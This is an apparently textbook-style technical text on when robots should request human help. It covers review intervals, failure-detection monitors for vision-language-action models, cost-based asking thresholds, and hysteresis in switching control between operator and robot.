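With a 30-second review (r = 0.5) and one error every 100 minutes (e = 0.01), the best interval is √100, or 10 minutes.

| Minutes between reviews | Cost of reviewing | Cost of redoing work | Total cost | Minutes lost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
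| 2 | 0.250 | 0.010 | 0.260 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 7.5 |
| 60 | 0.008 | 0.300 | 0.308 | 18.5 |

Reviewing every two minutes wastes the operator's time, and reviewing every hour wastes the robot's. The total time wasted changes fairly little for intervals between 5 and 20 minutes, so a rough estimate of the error rate is good enough. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of four, the interval is wrong by a factor of two and the total time wasted is 25% above the minimum.

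The formula gives the same weight to a minute of the operator's time as to a minute of the robot's, and it applies only to errors that spoil later work. If the robot drops one item and carries on normally, discovering this later doesn't spoil anything else. The 60-minute row somewhat overstates the loss because the formula double-counts work that would be spoiled by two errors in the same hour. Counting that work once gives a total of about 0.26.

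A review may take longer when there is more work to check. If the extra time is proportional to the amount of work, it adds the same review time per minute of work at every interval, so it doesn't affect the best interval T. Of the review time, only the fixed part affects the best T, and much of that part is spent getting oriented. Cutting the fixed part to a quarter would halve the best T.

The formula also assumes that every review finds the error. If each review has a 50% chance of finding it, an error gets past one review on average before it is caught, and spoils an average of 1.5T minutes of work instead of 0.5T. The best interval falls to about 5.8 minutes, and the lowest possible loss rises from 0.10 to 0.17. Reviewing more often may not fully compensate for missed errors, because people can start approving without looking when reviews are frequent.

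The calculation covers only one robot. If all 20 robots were stacking pallets and each needed a 30-second review every 10 minutes, the reviews would fill the operator's entire day.

### Acts that cannot be undone

The formula assumes that the robot can redo spoiled work. Suppose instead that it puts damaged goods into a shredder and sometimes shreds a sound item by mistake. Reviewing every two minutes instead of every 10 lets the operator discover the mistake after one minute on average rather than five, but the item is lost either way.

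If H is the cost of losing an item, measured in minutes of work, the cost per minute becomes

C = r/T + eH

The second term no longer depends on T. Making T longer only reduces the burden of reviewing, so the formula's total is lowest with no reviews. A later review might help prevent the next mistake, but it can't recover the item. To prevent the loss, the review has to come before the act, whatever interval the formula gives for the rest of the work.

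MOSAIC has a decision point of this kind, where a geologist chooses the spot on a rock before the wheeled robot grinds away the surface and measures it. Oberacker and colleagues chose this arrangement because choosing the spot is hard to automate reliably, but it also means that a person has seen the rock before grinding starts.

The designer can still avoid interrupting the operator for every item. In the warehouse, the robot could put goods that look damaged in a holding bin, where a mistake is easy to reverse. The operator could then check the whole bin at once before the robot empties it into the shredder.

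## Choosing the signal that prompts a request

What the robot should measure depends on why it might need a person. So far, the warehouse robot has decided when to ask for help by estimating the chance that a pick will fail. That estimate doesn't help when an order is for "the blue bottle" and the bin holds two, because the robot could easily lift either one.

### Four reasons to ask

| Reason | Warehouse example | What the robot could measure | What the person can supply |
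|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | "The blue bottle", with two in the bin | How many objects fit the words | Which one the customer wants |
| Unfamiliar situation | Boxes in new shrink-wrap | How much the picture differs from the training pictures | An interpretation of the scene |
| Missing skill | A mesh bag that a suction gripper can't hold | How often this kind of pick has worked before | Another way to get the item out |
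| Likely or costly failure | A glass vase on top of a stack | The chance of a drop, and its cost | Approval, or a safer plan |

These reasons often occur separately. The new shrink-wrap may be easy to lift. The mesh bag may be familiar because the robot has already dropped it a hundred times. The vase may be no more likely to fall than a bag of socks, but dropping it would be far worse.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

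Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what a model has learned, and more training examples reduce it. For example, a robot trained only on cardboard boxes has epistemic uncertainty about its first shrink-wrapped pack. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that more examples would not remove. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of it to demonstrators who do the same task in several valid ways. If half of them pick up a cup by the handle and half by the rim, a robot that learns from them may plan either grasp. Both grasps work, so variation in the robot's planned actions doesn't necessarily mean that it is about to fail.

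Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the standard way of separating the two:

Var(a) = E_θ[Var(a | θ)] + Var_θ[E(a | θ)]

Here, a is the planned action and θ is one version of the model that fits the training data. The first term is the aleatoric part, the average spread of actions within each version. The second is the epistemic part, the spread between the versions' average actions.

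Suppose the gripper can aim 3 cm to the left of a cup's centre, at the handle, or 3 cm to the right, at the rim. With a familiar cup, every version of the model aims left half the time and right half the time. The variance within each version is 9 cm² and their averages are the same, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. With a strange cup, half the versions always aim left and the other half always aim right. The variance is zero within each version and 9 cm² between them, so all the uncertainty is epistemic, even though the total variance is the same as for the familiar cup.

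### Disagreement among planned actions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into motion. Many current models, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5, start from random numbers and refine them into a short series of planned movements. The simplest monitor runs this process several times on the same image, with different random numbers, and measures how much the plans vary. This variation mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty, because every run uses the same model.

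Lee and Har keep the random numbers fixed and change the model instead. They make four copies and slightly alter each copy's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The original and the copies all receive the same image and instruction, but the robot carries out only the original's plan. The monitor calculates the variance across the five plans for each planned step and direction of movement, and averages the results into a score. It raises an alarm if the average of the five most recent scores exceeds a threshold calibrated on successful runs. They expect small changes to the weights to barely affect the plan where the training data determined it well.

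They tested both monitors with π0.5 in LIBERO-PRO, a simulator of household tasks. In 6,000 runs, objects stood in new places, looked different or had new surroundings, and the thresholds had been set without accounting for these changes. The probability that a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one averaged 0.87 for the altered copies and 0.81 for repeated sampling; guessing would give 0.5. The altered copies did better in all 12 groups of tasks, but reached only 0.64 in the hardest group, where objects had moved.

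Repeated sampling is still a fairly good signal, despite the cup example, probably because aleatoric measures can partly track missing knowledge by accident. In simulations by Keller and colleagues, a model's plans also varied more on tasks for which it had no demonstrations.

Both monitors add computing time for every plan. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing plans the robot has already made. The robot might plan 30 movements, carry out ten and then plan again, so the last 20 movements of the old plan overlap with the new one. The monitor measures the gap between the overlapping parts and divides it by the arm's speed, because a 1 cm gap matters more in slow, precise work. It also smooths the score heavily, since an occasional change of plan is normal. The score is therefore high when the robot keeps switching between the handle and the rim, but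 not when it sticks to either grasp.

### Distance from the training data

A monitor can also measure unfamiliarity directly from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally for each input. Seligmann and colleagues record the mean and spread of these activations on the training data, then calculate how far the current ones lie from the mean relative to the usual spread. For a single activation with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 would score ((16 − 10)/2)² = 9.

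They combined this with the comparison of successive plans, so that either detector could trigger an alarm. Neither detector needs examples of failure. On real robots running π0.5, they scored each detector from 0 to 1 on how many failures it caught and how many of its alarms were correct. In a precise task with blocks, comparing plans scored 0.95, unfamiliarity 0.73 and the combination 0.81. In a long task with a drawer, the scores were 0.62, 0.69 and 0.68, respectively. The combination wasn't the best on either task, but it beat the weaker detector on both, so the designer didn't have to know in advance which detector would be weaker.

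But unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. Keller and colleagues gave SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, separate detectors for the camera images, the instruction and the arm's position, then changed these inputs in simulation. The wrist-camera detector scored 0.82, on the same scale as Lee and Har's, at telling slightly noisy images from clean ones, but the noise didn't measurably reduce the robot's success. When they blacked out the wrist camera, the detector scored 1.00 and the robot failed every time.

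Separate detectors could help a robot ask a better question, such as whether someone can clean the wrist camera, but they can't detect a strange combination of familiar inputs. When Keller and colleagues gave the robot a familiar instruction that named objects absent from the scene, every separate detector scored 0.50. Two detectors that used activations from after the model had combined its inputs scored 0.81 and 0.99.

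A request also has to reach someone who can do better than the robot. Keller and colleagues used a second model, trained on many of these changes, as a stand-in for a person. When they heavily reworded the instruction, the second model succeeded in 58% of runs, compared with 13% for the original. When something hid part of the target, the second model did 9 percentage points worse than the original, so a robot that asked for help whenever the view was unfamiliar would have done worse by asking.

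### Probes trained on failures

A probe is a small network that computes a failure score from a larger model's activations. Gu and colleagues' SAFE (2025) is the probe that later work most often uses for comparison. It learns from recorded successes and failures, and treats every step of a failed run as an example of failure. Park, Li and colleagues point out in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) that this mislabels many good steps. For example, a robot may pick up a carrot correctly and go wrong only when putting it in the bowl.

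Their own probe also needs only a success or failure label for each run. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. It also finds the sharpest rise in score within each failed run and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. The probe was tested in the LIBERO simulator on tasks it had not trained on. Results are given as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of failed runs that the monitor flags and the percentage of successful runs that it doesn't flag. The probe scored 83% with the model OpenVLA and 89% with π0, compared with 78% and 80% for the better version of SAFE. With OpenVLA, a detector based on distance from recorded runs fell from 67% on familiar tasks to 51% on new ones, which is close to guessing.

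In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data instead. They trained their probe only on the steps before a failure, because later steps would teach it to recognise failures that had already happened, such as a box on the floor. They had Google's Gemini model label the videos to identify when each failure happened.

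They scored each probe by the share of failures it caught at or before the moment of failure, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. On simulated skills absent from the training data, their probe averaged 39% and SAFE 30%. On new tasks that used familiar skills, both averaged about 40%.

The probe also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp. Including the predicted type in a request could help an operator get oriented faster. On a real robot, though, the probe's first guess on new tasks was only 8% more accurate than always naming the most common type.

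### Predicted progress

Some models also predict how close the robot is to finishing. In *LM-X*, Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained one on more than 20,000 hours of robot recordings, including over 1,000 hours of failed attempts. During training, each remaining step counts as −1 and a failed ending adds a large penalty. A successful run with 40 steps left therefore has a value of about −40, which rises towards zero as the robot finishes. A drop in the predicted value suggests something has gone wrong. In one sorting task, the value fell when the arm turned away from a yellow object without picking it up.

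On unseen runs of seven real tasks, the model's predicted progress had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with actual progress. For failure warnings, Lou and colleagues used another of the model's outputs, its estimate of the variance in its own movements, and raised an alarm when that estimate rose sharply several times in a row.

Slow progress can also be a misleading trigger. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin's switcher reacted to operators who had slowed down on purpose, and a warehouse robot that pauses to let a colleague reach into the bin could cause a similar false alarm.

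### How much warning real robots give

The tests on real robots measure different things, so their results are hard to rank.

| Test | Robot and tasks | Changed from training? | Main result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Har | One arm putting a cup in a box | Yes: a black cup instead of a green one | 82.5% balanced accuracy; alarms came on average 51% of the way through failed runs | Threshold aimed at 5% or less with the green cup |
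| Park and colleagues | One arm, with cube and kitchen tasks | Yes: new tasks | 91% balanced accuracy on cubes, 97% in the kitchen | Thresholds aimed at 15% to 25% |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | Eight tasks | Yes: one task left out of training at a time | 26% of failures caught at or before the moment of failure | Averaged over rates from 0 to 40% |
| Lou and colleagues | Seven tasks on four kinds of robot | No: new runs of trained tasks | Average warning of 1.54 seconds | 10% of successful runs |

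Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a monitor tends to miss failures or interrupt good runs, a difference that matters a great deal to a designer. Lee and Har's test had 20 failures and 30 successes. A monitor that missed seven failures but raised no false alarms would score 82.5%, and so would one that missed only one failure but interrupted nine good runs. A simpler novelty detector scored higher in this test, at 91%, possibly because an unfamiliar view is more closely tied to failure in a single task.

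Timing partly explains the gap between 97% and 26%. Park and colleagues' balanced accuracy counts an alarm at any point in a failed run, while Podolinsky and colleagues' measure counts only alarms that come in time to prevent the failure. SAFE shows a similar gap, scoring 80% and 88% on Park and colleagues' new tasks and 25% on Podolinsky and colleagues'. Random alarms would average at most about 20% on the stricter measure, so neither probe did much better than chance on a new real task. The robots and tasks also differed, which may explain some of the gap.

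An average warning of 1.54 seconds is too short for an operator who needs 30 seconds to answer. The robot would have to stop by itself when the alarm goes off and then send the request. This works if it can safely hold still with a box in its gripper, but not if it is halfway through pouring a liquid. The average also leaves out how many failures came with no warning.

False alarms may be the bigger problem. The 20 warehouse robots make 1,200 picks an hour between them. If nearly all of those picks succeeded and the robots raised a false alarm on 10% of the successful ones, the operator would get almost 120 needless questions an hour, about as many as one person can answer.

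### Starting when there is nothing to do

All these monitors depend on the robot having a sensible task. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six versions of vision-language-action models an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen, from 200 starting positions each. All six moved the robot every time. Five completed a task nobody had asked for, such as putting a bowl on the stove, in 30.5% to 94% of runs.

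The problem persisted when the instructions weren't empty. Two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T model still performed an unrequested task in 61% to 73% of runs when told to do something impossible. Jang and colleagues trace this to the training data, which pair every instruction with a demonstration of movement. Some developers delete the moments when the robot stands still, so the model has no examples of waiting.

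The researchers tried three remedies. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the six models. The second method compared the first plan with the plan for an empty instruction and kept the robot still if the two were nearly the same. This worked on empty and meaningless instructions for five of the six models, but an impossible instruction can change the plan enough that the robot still moves. Finally, they retrained one model with examples of holding still. It then completed no tasks on empty or meaningless instructions, but the arm reliably stayed still in only one of three training runs, and impossible instructions still made it move.

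A designer therefore can't count on such a model to stay still when it should ask for help. Before moving, the robot needs a separate check that it can carry out the instruction in the current scene. Keller and colleagues' detectors for strange combinations of inputs might provide part of that check. Neither study tested instructions with two reasonable meanings, such as the order for the blue bottle. Detecting those requires comparing the possible meanings, which a language-model planner can do before the robot moves.

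### Task features and the operator's state

Some useful triggers need no access to the model. The designer may already know that certain items are heavy, fragile or new to the warehouse. The robots can also record their attempts. Carnegie Mellon's assembly robots, for example, lowered their estimate of success on the next attempt after a first failure.

Even a simple count can work well. Keller and colleagues compared nine uncertainty scores by how well they predicted a model's success rate on ten simulated tasks. The best score had a rank correlation of 0.77, while the number of training demonstrations per task reached 0.82. In the warehouse, the robots could ask about any type of item they have successfully picked fewer than 20 times. Staff can understand and check this rule, but it can't distinguish a crushed box from the good ones in the same bin.

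Starting position is also a limited predictor of success. In Keller and colleagues' tests, after some further training, 44% of the variation in success was between repeated runs of the same model from the same position. A trigger checked only before a pick can't predict that variation, so the robot also needs one that works during the pick.

The operator's state can also be a trigger. If someone is driving a robot by hand and stops responding, the robot could take back control and stop. If the operator is busy with an urgent question, another robot could delay a minor one. The system might estimate the operator's state from the number of waiting questions, the time since the last input, or where the operator is looking. In Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin's experiment, the switcher responded to the operator's state indirectly. When operators turned to the card task, the robot's progress slowed and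 the switcher could take over.

These measurements are easy to misread, because an operator who takes 50 seconds instead of 30 may be tired or may have a harder picture to judge. The measurements also don't show whether a robot needs help, so they are better for deciding when to send a request than whether one is necessary.

### What each signal misses

| Signal | Problem it can miss | Needless request it can cause |
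|---|---|---|
| Number of possible meanings | A clear order that the robot can't carry out | Two identical bottles, either of which would do |
| Variation among sampled plans | The same bad grasp every time | Two good ways to hold a cup |
| Disagreement among altered copies | A mistake that all the copies share | Copies that choose different good grasps |
| Conflict between successive plans | A smooth movement towards the wrong box | A sensible change of plan |
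| Distance from training data | A familiar item that often slips | Harmless new packaging |
| Probe trained on failures | A kind of failure absent from its training data | An awkward movement that the robot recovers from |
| Predicted progress | A sudden drop near the end of a good run | A deliberate pause |
| Task features | One damaged box of an easy type | An easy pick of a difficult type |
| Operator's state | A robot in trouble while the operator seems fine | A slow answer to a hard question |

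None of these signals reflects how bad a failure would be, so the vase and the socks can get the same score. The designer has to add that information separately.

Using several signals can catch failures that a single signal would miss, but it also adds false alarms. If two detectors each raise a false alarm on 5% of good picks and either one can prompt a request, as in Seligmann and colleagues' combination, the robot may request help needlessly on up to 10% of good picks. To keep the total at 5%, the designer would have to make at least one detector less sensitive, and it would then miss some failures it would otherwise have caught.

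## Setting the threshold from costs and error rates

The designer has to set a threshold for whatever the trigger measures. The right value depends on the cost of a mistake, the cost of asking the person, and how often the person answers incorrectly.

### Comparing the cost of acting with the cost of asking

Suppose the robot errs with probability p and the person with probability q. An error costs C, whoever makes it, and asking costs c, including the delay. If the robot acts, the expected cost is pC. If it asks, the expected cost is c + qC. Asking is cheaper when pC > c + qC, and dividing by C gives the rule:

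ask when p > q + c/C

For the warehouse, we measure losses in minutes of work. The operator is wrong 2% of the time, and a question takes two minutes: 30 seconds for the answer and 90 seconds for the robot to return to the bin. The table applies the rule to three items, each with a 10% chance of failure.

| Item | Cost of an error (C) | Threshold | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of asking |
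|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socks | 10 | 0.22 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Jar of sauce | 100 | 0.04 | 10 | 4 |
| Glass vase | 1,000 | 0.022 | 100 | 22 |

The robot should pick up the socks without asking, and ask about the jar and the vase. No single threshold gives the right result for all three. The 20% threshold from the earlier example is about right for socks, but it would let the robot attempt a vase with a 19% chance of breaking it, for an expected loss of 190 minutes instead of 22. A threshold of 2.2% for everything would make the robot ask the operator about socks too often.

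The threshold never falls below the person's error rate, q. As C grows, c/C approaches zero and the threshold approaches q, so a robot that errs less often than the person should not ask, however valuable the item. For the vase, q matters far more than the cost of a question. If the operator is wrong about vases 5% of the time, the threshold rises from 0.022 to 0.052. The designer should measure q on the picks that robots refer to the operator, which are probably harder than average. If an error costs less than a question, the threshold is above 1 and the robot should never ask.

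In 1970, C. K. Chow derived a version of the rule for software that sorts things into categories and may decline to answer. A wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs c, so the program should decline when its chance of error is at least c. This is the warehouse rule with C = 1 and a person who is never wrong. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost of declining that can differ for every input, so each case again has its own threshold.

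Sometimes nobody answers, and the robot leaves the item out of the order. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) covers a similar case, a program that turns medical questions into database queries and can withhold its result. A correct result scores +1, a wrong one scores −λ, and withholding a result that the program could have delivered scores 0. Delivering is worthwhile when the chance of being correct is at least λ/(1 + λ), or 80% for λ = 4. The cost rule gives the same threshold if both costs are measured as points lost relative to a correct result. For λ = 4, withholding costs c = 1 and an error costs C = 5, so the program should withhold when its chance of error exceeds 20%.

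### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule assumes that p is accurate. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when a program's confidence is only an estimate from data, as it nearly always is.

The time wasted by a wrong estimate depends on how far the true risk, p, is from the threshold, t. Asking loses an average of c + qC minutes, which equals tC, and acting loses pC, so choosing the wrong one wastes C × |p − t|. If the robot estimates a 3% risk of dropping a jar when the true risk is 10%, it picks up the jar without asking and wastes an average of 100 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 6 minutes. If it estimates 10% when the true risk is 3%, it asks a needless question and wastes one minute. For vases, estimating 2% when the true risk is 10% wastes 78 minutes per pick.

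Errors in a confidence estimate matter only when they put it on the wrong side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a program that should answer when it is more than 80% sure, so it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. A designer can therefore focus on calibrating the estimates near each threshold.

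This is hardest for the most costly errors, because their thresholds are low. Suppose the robot attempts 1,000 vases that it gives a 2.2% chance of breaking. If that estimate is right, about 22 will break, but the number could easily be 13 or 31 by chance. At ten vases a day, collecting even this rough evidence would take more than three months, and many vases would break. It may be better to send every vase to the operator until the robot has a record on cheaper glassware.

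A designer can also fix the number of requests instead of the threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method by Pietraszek that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of declined cases below a cap. In the warehouse, the robots could rank picks by C × (p − q), the expected saving from asking before subtracting the cost of the question. A vase with a 3% risk scores 10, a jar with a 10% risk scores 8, and socks with a 50% risk score 4.8. The operator would see the vase first, although its risk is the lowest. The ranking still relies on p, but the cap stops a badly calibrated monitor from sending the operator too many requests.

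Language models don't reliably apply a threshold they are given. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o, an old model, declined to answer 47% of questions when the instructed threshold was only 10%. It also cites work by Kim and Jung in which telling a model to abstain changed its behaviour more than the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. If a language model plans the robot's work, ordinary code should compare the estimate with the threshold.

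### Misses, false alarms and base rates

Many monitors raise an alarm or stay silent instead of giving a probability. They make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure with no alarm, and a false alarm is a warning about a pick that would have succeeded. The probability that an alarm is correct depends on both error rates and on the base rate, the share of all picks that fail.

Suppose 2% of the warehouse's 1,200 hourly picks would fail, which is 24 picks. A detector catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 1,176. Each hour it produces 21.6 real alarms and 58.8 false ones, or about 80 requests, of which about 27% are real. If the false-alarm rate rises to 8%, the robots send about 116 requests an hour, and about 19% are real. An operator working without pause can answer 120 an hour, but a queue would still form when requests arrive in bursts.

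The figure is only 27% because successful picks outnumber failures by 49 to 1, so false alarms on a small percentage of successful picks outnumber correct alarms on nearly all the failures. The same detector would give a very different figure if the failure rate changed.

| Picks that would fail | False-alarm rate | Requests per hour | Share that are real | Failures missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
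| 0.5% | 5% | 65 | 8% | 0.6 |
| 2% | 5% | 80 | 27% | 2.4 |
| 2% | 8% | 116 | 19% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 5% | 162 | 67% | 12 |

As the robots improve, each request for help is less likely to be necessary. If their picking failure rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, the operator still gets 65 requests an hour, but 11 out of 12 are needless, and operators may learn to dismiss them.

The share of alarms that are real is also the p in the cost rule, because it is the chance of failure once the alarm has gone off. With 5% false alarms, p is 0.27, which is above the threshold of 0.22 for socks, so asking is just worthwhile. With 8% false alarms, p is 0.19, and asking about socks loses more time than it saves. The next table gives the total cost per hour, in minutes of work, if every item in the warehouse were of one kind. The total includes missed failures, time spent on questions and the operator's own mistakes.

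| Scheme | All socks (C = 10) | All jars (C = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 240 | 2,400 |
| Detector with 5% false alarms | 201 | 562 |
| Detector with 8% false alarms | 278 | 703 |

The detector with 8% false alarms is worse than no detector when the warehouse holds socks, but either detector prevents most of the loss when it holds jars.

A more sensitive detector usually misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms. Suppose a more sensitive setting catches 95% of failures instead of 90%, and false alarms rise from 5% to 8%. The robots then send about 36 extra requests an hour to catch 1.2 extra failures, so only 3.3% of the extra requests involve a real failure. The designer should compare the threshold with this 3.3%, not with the average over all requests. Because 3.3% is below the jar's 4% threshold but above the vase's 2.2%, the extra sensitivity is worth having for the vase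 but not for jars. The ROC curve plots the share of failures caught against the false-alarm rate for every setting of a detector. The reject-option survey credits Tortorella (2000) with a rule that finds the best setting directly from this curve and the costs.

### Separate thresholds for taking over and handing back

A question about a bin ends when the operator answers, but when a person takes the controls, the designer needs a second rule for returning control to the robot. Using the same threshold in both directions can make control switch back and forth. Suppose a person takes over when the estimated risk exceeds 0.22 and the robot takes over again when the estimate falls below 0.22. If successive estimates are 0.21, 0.23, 0.21 and 0.24, control switches three times, although the situation has hardly changed.

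The remedy is to return control to the robot only at a clearly lower value, such as 0.10. In the example, the person would take over at 0.23 and keep control. Engineers call this hysteresis, and a household thermostat uses it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds. *Eureka* (2026) applies it to software agents that switch between two ways of working, because with one shared threshold, small errors in the estimates could make the system keep switching back and forth.

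*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that such a gap guarantees a minimum time between switches if the score changes smoothly. For example, if the estimated risk can change by at most 0.02 per second, it takes at least six seconds to go from 0.22 to 0.10. Real estimates can jump from one camera image to the next, so a designer may also need to smooth them or add a wait after each switch. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin's switcher did both, but its wait of a couple of seconds was too short.

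Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, put a number on the burden of switching:

burden = L × (number of switches) + (number of actions the person takes)

L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. If a person takes over ten times for two actions each, there are 20 switches and the burden is 20L + 20. If the person takes over twice for ten actions each, the burden is 4L + 20. If a switch takes 15 actions, because the person has to stop other work and get oriented, the burdens are 320 and 80.

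LazyDAgger is a method for training a robot with a person's help. Its predecessor, SafeDAgger, gave the person control whenever a classifier predicted that the robot's action would differ too much from the person's, and returned control as soon as the prediction improved. LazyDAgger returns control only when the difference falls below a lower threshold. While the person is in control, it measures that difference by comparing the person's command with the one the robot would have given, instead of using the classifier's prediction.

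On three simulated movement tasks, with a program standing in for the person, LazyDAgger made 60% fewer switches on average than SafeDAgger. With a real robot handling fabric, it also made 60% fewer switches and had a 60% higher success rate. The separate thresholds may not account for all of the improvement, because LazyDAgger also added random noise to the person's commands during training to expose the robot to more situations.

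A wider gap keeps the person at the controls for longer. In a simulated fabric-smoothing task, LazyDAgger needed fewer switches than SafeDAgger but more actions from the supervisor. Suppose a wide gap gives 4 switches and 60 actions, and a narrow one gives 20 switches and 20 actions. The wide gap is less work only if a switch takes longer than 2.5 actions. An operator already watching the robot with a hand on the joystick may switch faster than that, so the narrow gap could be better.

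### Deriving both thresholds from the cost of switching

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) derives the gap from costs instead of having the designer pick it. Its method, Flip-Team, gives the person and the robot one shared cost, and only one of them has control at a time. Each switch adds a cost *h* for the person's effort to reorient and a cost *a* on the robot's side. The person's propensity to override, *s*, is the likelihood that they step in when the robot hasn't asked to hand over.

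Let V_R be the expected cost of the rest of the task if the robot has control next, and V_H the expected cost if the person does. While the robot is in control, the team has three sensible choices.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the robot in control | V_R |
| The person overrides without the robot's agreement | h + s × V_H + (1 − s) × V_R |
| Both agree to switch | h + a + V_H |

Let D = V_R − V_H, the saving from having the person in control. Overriding beats leaving the robot alone when D is at least h/s. It beats an agreed switch when D is at most a/(1 − s). Both can be true only if h/s ≤ a/(1 − s), which rearranges to

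s ≥ h/(h + a)

With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the critical propensity is 0.6. If the operator's propensity is lower, the designer shouldn't count on them to step in unprompted. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting the operator or making the switch easier. If the propensity stays well above the critical value, the operator may be intervening too much.

While the person is in control, the team should hand control back only if the robot's cost would be lower than the person's by at least h + a, or 0.5. With s = 0.7, an override is worthwhile when the person's cost would be lower than the robot's by at least 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Because switching has costs, the thresholds for taking over and handing back are separate, and whoever has control keeps it between them.

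The published conditions test whether an agreed switch is better than an override, but not whether it is better than leaving the robot in control. With s = 0.3, an agreed switch meets them once D exceeds about 0.29, even though the switch has a cost of 0.5. A designer should therefore also require D to exceed h + a.

The meaning of s is a bigger problem. The second row of the table includes h even when control doesn't change hands. That makes sense if the person tries to take over and fails, which is how Banik and Hovakimyan's companion paper, *Flip-Team* (2026), defines the probability. But h doesn't apply to a person who never steps in. If h applied only to actual takeovers, an override would be worthwhile whenever D exceeded h, whatever the value of s, and there would be no critical propensity.

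Flip-Team can estimate s while the robot works. Over repeated runs, it divides the number of overrides at each step by the number of times the person could have overridden. Within a run, it updates a running estimate:

new s = λ × old s + (1 − λ) × (1 if the person overrides, otherwise 0)

With λ = 0.9, an estimate of 0.5 falls to about 0.30 after five steps without an override, and one override then raises it to about 0.37. A low estimate could mean that the operator has stopped paying attention, or that the robot has been doing well and given the operator no reason to step in.

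Banik and Hovakimyan tested the switching rule in a simulation of a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, that had to descend to a target height. Each run lasted three seconds, and they averaged the results of 1,000 runs with random starting states. A second control program stood in for the person, with a propensity set in advance at 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.4. They gave Flip-Team these values, so the simulation did not test the running estimate.

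| Strategy | Total cost | Average switches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot always in control | 45.6 | 0 |
| Simulated person always in control | 43.2 | 0 |
| One error threshold in both directions | 55.3 | 0.92 |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% below that of the simulated person and 11% below that of the robot alone, but the paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%. The single error threshold did worse than never switching, apparently because it switched at the wrong times. Rapid switching can't explain the result, since the threshold triggered less than one switch per run on average.

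The advantage was smaller still in the companion paper's simulation of a lane-keeping car, where an upper bound on Flip-Team's cost was about 1% lower than the bound for constant human control. In a simpler simulation in the same paper, the critical propensity was 0.636, but overriding became worthwhile only at about 0.68 because D also has to fall in the right range.

No real operators took part in any of these tests, and Banik and Hovakimyan leave it to later work to calibrate the propensity to match them. The critical value is therefore more useful as a reminder to consider switching costs than as a number to program into a robot.

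### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

The cost rule applies to one decision at a time, but when a single error would end the job, small risks add up across decisions. A robot that takes a 0.1% risk of catastrophe on each of 5,000 decisions has less than a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether a learning system can avoid catastrophe while asking a limited number of questions. At each step, the system sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who gives the action to take. The system never learns how risky its own actions were, only what the mentor would do. As the number of steps, T, grows, Plaut and colleagues want the system's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks to approach zero.

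Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, a system becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of decisions on which it asks its mentor approaches zero, even if the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region doesn't help in any other. A system that rarely asks gets no answer in most regions and has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but together they make catastrophe nearly certain.

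The positive theorems also assume that the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known family simple enough to learn by ordinary means. To keep wrong actions rare, the algorithm maintains a set of candidate policies, asks the mentor at random moments, and gives more weight to the candidates that agree with the answers. To keep any wrong action from being very dangerous, it checks each proposed action before carrying it out. It looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked because the case was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor.

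A system that has to run longer without a catastrophe can rely less on resemblance between situations, so the distance that counts as too different shrinks as the number of steps, T, grows. If a single number describes each situation, the algorithm sets the limit at T^(−2/3), which is 0.01 for 1,000 steps and 0.0001 for a million.

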